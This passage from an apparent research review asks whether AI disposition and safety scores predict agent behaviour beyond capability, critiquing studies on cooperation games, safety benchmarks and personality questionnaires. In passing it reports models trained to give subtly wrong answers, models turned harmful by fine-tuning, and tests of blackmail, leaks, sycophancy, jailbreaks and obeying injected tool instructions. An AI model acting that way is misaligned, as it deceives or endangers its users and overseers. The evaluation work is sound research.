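MMLU scores were essentially unchanged with the first two characters (standard errors were about three points). Scores on other benchmarks changed more. With the "flourishing" character, for example, Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 55 to 48 percent, while its score on a common-sense test rose from 60 to 70. Capability therefore held on average, but not on every test.

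The "misaligned" character lowered Llama's MMLU score by more than 13 points. Maiya and colleagues suggest that this may be by design, because they had trained that character to give subtly wrong answers. If so, the model may still know the right answers, and its score fell because its disposition changed. Disposition can thus contaminate capability scores, as well as the reverse. A researcher who controlled for MMLU would then treat some of this model's dishonesty as low ability and remove it from the comparison.

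In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The control models were trained only on correct advice, so fine-tuning itself couldn't explain a difference. Training on the harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

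One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its behaviour matched the control's even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and changed only at 90 percent. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Reasoning may help a model find the preferred answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did. Kaplan is less certain of that estimate.

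By contrast, reasoning reduced GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game. Reasoning can therefore make a model's disposition look better or worse, depending on the test.

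## Predicting AI behaviour from disposition scores with capability controlled

To fully test a disposition score, researchers need every model's disposition score, its capability score, and an outcome measured outside the disposition test. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) comes closest to this.

### Cooperation in games and in scientific teams

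Kumar and colleagues had 41 downloadable models from 12 families play six economic games, normally with ten copies of a model split into two groups of five. They then had copies of the same model work as a research group. Four teams, sharing one computation budget, in turn described a data set, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The data were synthetic, so the right answers were known. An AI judge rated each report's accuracy, quality and completeness.

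The regression used one measure per game to predict these ratings, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. It controlled for model size, extended reasoning and scores on three benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics). The table gives the coefficients for the games.

| Game measure | Cooperative choice | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
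| Effort, when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | High | .019 | −.039 | −.096 |
| Amount taken from a common pool | Low | −.065 | .651 | .043 |
| The same, when players can punish one another | Low | .020 | −.520 | .311 |
| Contribution to the group's pot | High | −.052 | .151 | −.268 |
| Contribution towards averting a shared loss | Just enough | .002 | .013 | −.023 |
| Amount withdrawn for team production | 6 out of 10 | −.023 | −.162 | −.232 |

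The 95 percent credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, excludes zero for 17 of the 18 coefficients. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is "not reducible to general ability". They don't publish the regression without the capability controls, or the one with the controls but without the games, so it is unknown how much the games add to the prediction beyond capability. The full equation explains 30 percent of the variance in accuracy, 53 percent in quality and 29 percent in completeness, but these figures include the effects of the task and the other conditions.

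The coefficients also don't show that more cooperative models write better reports. The first four measures have a clear cooperative direction, but more cooperation goes with a better rating in only four of their 12 coefficients. The two common-pool measures come from nearly the same game, yet their coefficients for quality are large and have opposite signs. A model that took one standard deviation more in both games would gain .13 in quality, not .65. This looks like suppression, so neither coefficient means much without the other.

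In the last game, each player pays for what they withdraw, and both teams must produce enough for anyone to earn the reward. If everyone withdraws 6, each player earns 14, and if everyone withdraws 10, each earns 10. If everyone withdraws 5, production fails and each loses 5. Kumar and colleagues interpret the negative coefficients as a benefit of conserving resources, but a linear coefficient can't separate sensible restraint from withdrawing so little that production fails and everyone loses.

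The credible intervals are probably much too narrow. The regression has 3,473 observations, about 85 per model, but each model's game scores are the same in all of its observations. The published equation has no term for other differences in performance between models. If such differences account for a fifth of the unexplained variance, the intervals should be about four times as wide. Nearly all the accuracy results would then be compatible with zero, but the team-production results for quality and completeness would not.

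#### Weak controls and a loose budget

The capability controls contain visible errors. Qwen3.5 9B scores 82 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 51 percent on MATH-500. The much smaller Qwen3 0.6B scores 23 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 55 percent on MATH-500. The MATH-500 scores rank these two models in the wrong order, so they are a poor control for capability. An imperfect control can make disposition scores appear to add predictive value when they don't. None of the controls measures how well a model independently analyses data with tools, which is probably the most important skill for the task.

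The shared budget rarely constrained the models either. At Kumar and colleagues' prices, a run with median token use cost about 15 cents, and the smallest budget was 50 cents. Only two of the 41 models averaged more than 50 cents per run, and budget size had no detectable effect on any outcome. The task therefore gave the models little opportunity to show the restraint that the common-pool games measure.

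Kumar and colleagues recommend the games as an efficient way to screen models, and estimate that about 20 simulations give a reliable score. Three runs of the science task take about as long and would measure the desired outcome directly, so a buyer may not need the games.

### Safety scores and agents' conduct

Wang and colleagues correlated safety benchmark scores with results on separate tests, controlling for knowledge. The table gives each outcome's correlation with knowledge, then its partial correlations with three safety scores. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material its tools return.

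| Predictor | Success at customer-service tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alone | .60 | −.44 | .08 |
| R-Judge, safe records cleared | −.09 | .37 | −.11 |
| InjecAgent | .16 | .28 | .21 |
| AgentHarm | −.23 | .13 | .72 |

The middle column is the most interesting for incremental validity, because blackmail and leaking are further from what the benchmarks test than jailbreaks are. All three partial correlations are positive, but none is statistically significant. The study had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .40, so whether these benchmarks predict anything beyond capability remains an open question.

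AgentHarm and the jailbreak test overlap in what they measure. The .72 correlation between them is statistically significant, but this depends on which models completed AgentHarm. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of individual models, the 95 percent interval ran from .17 to .97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored .90 for safety, the interval would have included zero.

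Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether information about propensities helps predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They rated questions on 18 abilities and on propensities such as answering when one doesn't know. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong; guessing gives .50. When the predictor was trained on data from all six existing benchmarks, adding propensity ratings raised AUROC by only .0015, a gain that could easily be chance. When they tested the predictor on a benchmark it hadn't been trained on, the gain was .019, and prediction improved for 10 of the 12 models.

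This is evidence that ability ratings leave out some predictive information, but the gain from adding it is small. The added information describes the questions, not the models' dispositions, and the predicted outcome is whether an answer is correct. A firm therefore can't use the result to judge which of two equally capable agents will keep its promises.

None of these studies uses behaviour in deployment as the outcome. Wang and colleagues say that none of their outcomes estimates harm in deployment.

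### Questionnaires that don't predict behaviour

Integrity and conscientiousness tests rely on people's descriptions of themselves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with 12 models trained to follow instructions. The models completed questionnaires on the five main personality traits and on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour and pursue goals. They then did tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk task, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that most would earn points and some would lose them. In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

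About 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent ran in the direction expected from research on people, which is about the rate expected by chance. Some larger models did better, but only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, with 82 percent of the associations in the expected direction.

When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. A model's questionnaire scores may therefore show only that it can answer as an agreeable person would.

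The study did not control for capability, but this matters less because the questionnaires did not predict behaviour. Controlling for ability is unlikely to make them predictive, except through suppression. The more serious limitation is that the main analysis fitted a separate regression for each model. It tested whether a model acted differently in the runs where it described itself differently, whereas a buyer wants to know whether differences between models predict behaviour. Pooled analyses gave inconsistent results too, but they compared at most 12 models. The study also left out reasoning models.

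### What a sound analysis requires

#### An outcome that disposition should affect

Researchers should choose the outcome first, because how much a disposition score adds to prediction beyond capability depends on the outcome being predicted. In Wang and colleagues' data, more knowledgeable models did better at customer service but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks. An overall "agent performance" rating would hide both relations. A better outcome measure gives the model a real choice between a permitted and a forbidden action, and makes the forbidden one useful for its task.

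Deployment data are also hard to compare across models, because firms give their most capable models harder jobs and wider permissions, and so more opportunities to break rules. Researchers would need to assign comparable jobs to the models at random, or at least count violations per opportunity. They should also check a random sample of logs, since undetected violations would otherwise count as good behaviour, as undetected theft by employees does.

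#### A baseline that includes skill at the task

The capability baseline should include everything about ability that could affect the outcome. Model size is a particularly weak baseline because it is a poor guide to ability when models differ in age and training. In the data that Kumar and colleagues used, Qwen3.5 4B scored 79 percent on MMLU-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B scored 69 percent. *MTI* (2026), a system for profiling the temperament of AI agents, uses this baseline. It gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters the same profile as one with 7 billion, and cites the match as confirmation that its scores measure "disposition, not capability".

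General benchmarks control for capability better than model size does, but they can still miss the relevant skill, such as tool use. Wang and colleagues tried a separate benchmark of tool use in a pilot, but its scores depended mainly on exact syntax.

Researchers can also control for too much. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) inferred agents' abilities from their scores in situations where the players' interests partly conflict. The resulting profiles predicted scores better than each agent's average did. But an agent may score well in these situations because it is cooperative, so its "ability" profile may include disposition. Using that profile as a baseline could then remove part of what the researcher wants to study.

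The best baseline measures the same skill in a setting where disposition hardly matters. Yadav and colleagues came close to this by having software answer every request for information and scoring how well the agents completed their tasks. For the science teams, researchers could have each model do the whole analysis alone.

#### An analysis fixed in advance

Small samples make it easier for researchers to find an increment by choosing a scoring formula after seeing the results. R-Judge, for example, can be scored in at least three ways. Across the same 18 models, with capability controlled, its partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was .41 when the score counted safe records cleared, .19 when it gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, and −.46 when it counted unsafe records identified.

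Before seeing the outcomes, researchers should file a dated plan with an independent registry, listing the scoring formula, the baseline, the models, the reasoning settings and the rules for missing results. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules down before each stage, but nobody independently timestamped them, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. One useful rule set .30 as the lowest estimate that would justify collecting more R-Judge data, and they stopped when the estimate fell from .41 to .23 in a larger sample of 25 models.

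#### Prediction for families left out of the sample

A firm usually wants to predict how a new model will behave. The last step should therefore be to cross-validate by holding out one model family at a time and comparing predictions made with and without the disposition score. Models that share a base model belong in one family even if different companies released them.

Kumar and colleagues didn't set aside any model families for testing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set aside whole benchmarks, which tests whether their result extends to new questions but not whether it extends to new model families.

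### How many models are enough

With one control variable, the number of independent models needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a partial correlation r at the 5 percent level is approximately:

n = (2.80 / z)² + 4, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

| True partial correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| .50 | 30 |
| .40 | 48 |
| .30 | 86 |
| .20 | 195 |

In hiring, the revised average validities of .31 for ability and .31 for integrity imply a partial correlation of about .33 between integrity and job performance, controlling for ability. Detecting a partial correlation of that size among AI models would take about 73 independent models. If integrity's validity is .18, it would take about 218. Each additional control variable raises the required number by one.

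#### Why versions from one developer aren't independent

These numbers are valid only if each model provides separate evidence. Versions from one developer often share training data and methods for teaching preferred behaviour, and sometimes share a base model. Suppose one developer trains its models to cooperate and to respect permissions. Its ten versions may all score high on both, but they count as only one piece of evidence that the two go together. The link may come from that developer's training and be absent from other developers' models.

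*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) finds such clusters in records of agents at work. Claude versions 4.0 to 4.5 were among the highest scorers on a trait it calls "energetic", but Claude Opus 4.8 was among the lowest. A new version can therefore add some evidence, so several related models provide more evidence than one model, though less than the same number of unrelated models.

A rough formula for their value is:

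effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)·a·b]

Here n is the number of models, m is the number per developer, a is the share of the variance in disposition scores that lies between developers, and b is the same share for the part of the outcome that capability doesn't explain. Suppose a study has 48 models, six from each of eight developers, and a and b are both .50. The effective number of independent models is then about 21. Raising it to 48 would take 108 models from 18 developers. With the same eight developers, the effective number could never exceed 32, however many models they released.

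The same problem arises when researchers count different settings of one model as separate models. The 41 models in the science study include five pairs that are the same weights run with and without extended reasoning. *EigenBench* (2025), a measure of how well models' behaviour matches a set of values, combined each of five language models with each of five personas and treated the 25 combinations as separate models. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance in their scores and the language model for 21 percent. That sample is informative about personas, but it contains only five language models.

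#### Why more trials don't help

Running each model more often only measures the same models more precisely. The variance of the scores is:

variance of scores = true variance between models + (variance between trials / number of trials)

More trials shrink the second term, but most of the uncertainty about how a disposition relates to an outcome comes from having few models. If a study includes only five developers, a million trials would measure the differences among those five very accurately, but the relationship would still be estimated from only five data points.

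The second term is often small already. In the tests where Wang and colleagues could estimate the standard error of a model's score, it was at most a quarter of the standard deviation between models. Even if both scores had errors that large, unlimited trials would raise a correlation of .40 only to about .43. Kumar and colleagues ran 17,388 simulations of the science task, but their estimate of the relation still depends on 41 models from 12 families.

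### A worked example

Suppose the firm that wants an agent to negotiate with its suppliers tests 12 models, each from a different developer and built on a different base model. It chooses two outcomes in advance. The first is the percentage of deals the agent closes on terms that follow its instructions. The second is the percentage of promises it keeps when breaking them would save the firm money. The firm expects a cooperation score to help mainly in predicting the second.

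The firm also tests the model's negotiating skill against software that plays a supplier and honours every offer. The score is the percentage of good terms the model finds. The model makes no promises in this test, so its willingness to keep them can't affect the result. All the data are invented.

| Model | Capability | Cooperation | Negotiating skill | Deals closed correctly | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
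| A | 65 | 33 | 50 | 51 | 41 |
| B | 47 | 57 | 66 | 51 | 61 |
| C | 71 | 63 | 70 | 69 | 77 |
| D | 47 | 31 | 42 | 43 | 57 |
| E | 57 | 59 | 70 | 79 | 65 |
| F | 55 | 45 | 46 | 51 | 63 |
| G | 71 | 39 | 62 | 59 | 31 |
| H | 65 | 55 | 58 | 59 | 71 |
| I | 63 | 65 | 74 | 87 | 71 |
| J | 49 | 59 | 58 | 51 | 59 |
| K | 73 | 45 | 70 | 71 | 51 |
| L | 57 | 49 | 54 | 49 | 73 |

The cooperation score has zero correlation with capability, so it would pass any check for overlap with general ability. But it correlates .73 with negotiating skill, perhaps because the cooperation game also requires players to keep track of offers.

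The next table shows how well each set of predictors does. The errors come from cross-validation that holds out one developer's model at a time. Guessing the average of the other 11 models would give a typical error of 14.2 points for either outcome.

| Predictors | Deals: R² | Deals: error | Promises: R² | Promises: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | .26 | 12.6 | .04 | 15.4 |
| Capability and cooperation | .62 | 10.5 | .53 | 12.4 |
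| Capability and skill | .74 | 9.6 | .16 | 15.4 |
| Capability, skill and cooperation | .74 | 10.3 | .68 | 11.3 |

When capability is the only baseline predictor, the cooperation score seems to predict deals very well. Adding it raises R² by .36, an increase that would occur by chance less than one time in fifty, and reduces the prediction error by about two points. A firm that ran only this comparison would conclude that cooperative models close more deals.

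When the baseline includes negotiating skill, the cooperation score's increment for predicting deals falls to .005, and adding the score makes the predictions slightly worse. The score had predicted deals because it partly measured skill. To predict deals, the firm should use the skill test and ignore the cooperation score.

For promises, by contrast, adding the cooperation score to capability and skill raises R² from .16 to .68 and reduces the error from 15.4 to 11.3 points. An increment that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. If two models are equally capable and skilled, the firm has reason to prefer the more cooperative one for negotiations that depend on keeping promises.

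The strength of the relation is still uncertain, because the partial correlation of .79 has a 95 percent interval from about .31 to .95. Twelve models were enough to detect the relation only because the invented effect is so large. If the true partial correlation were .40, a study of this size would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.
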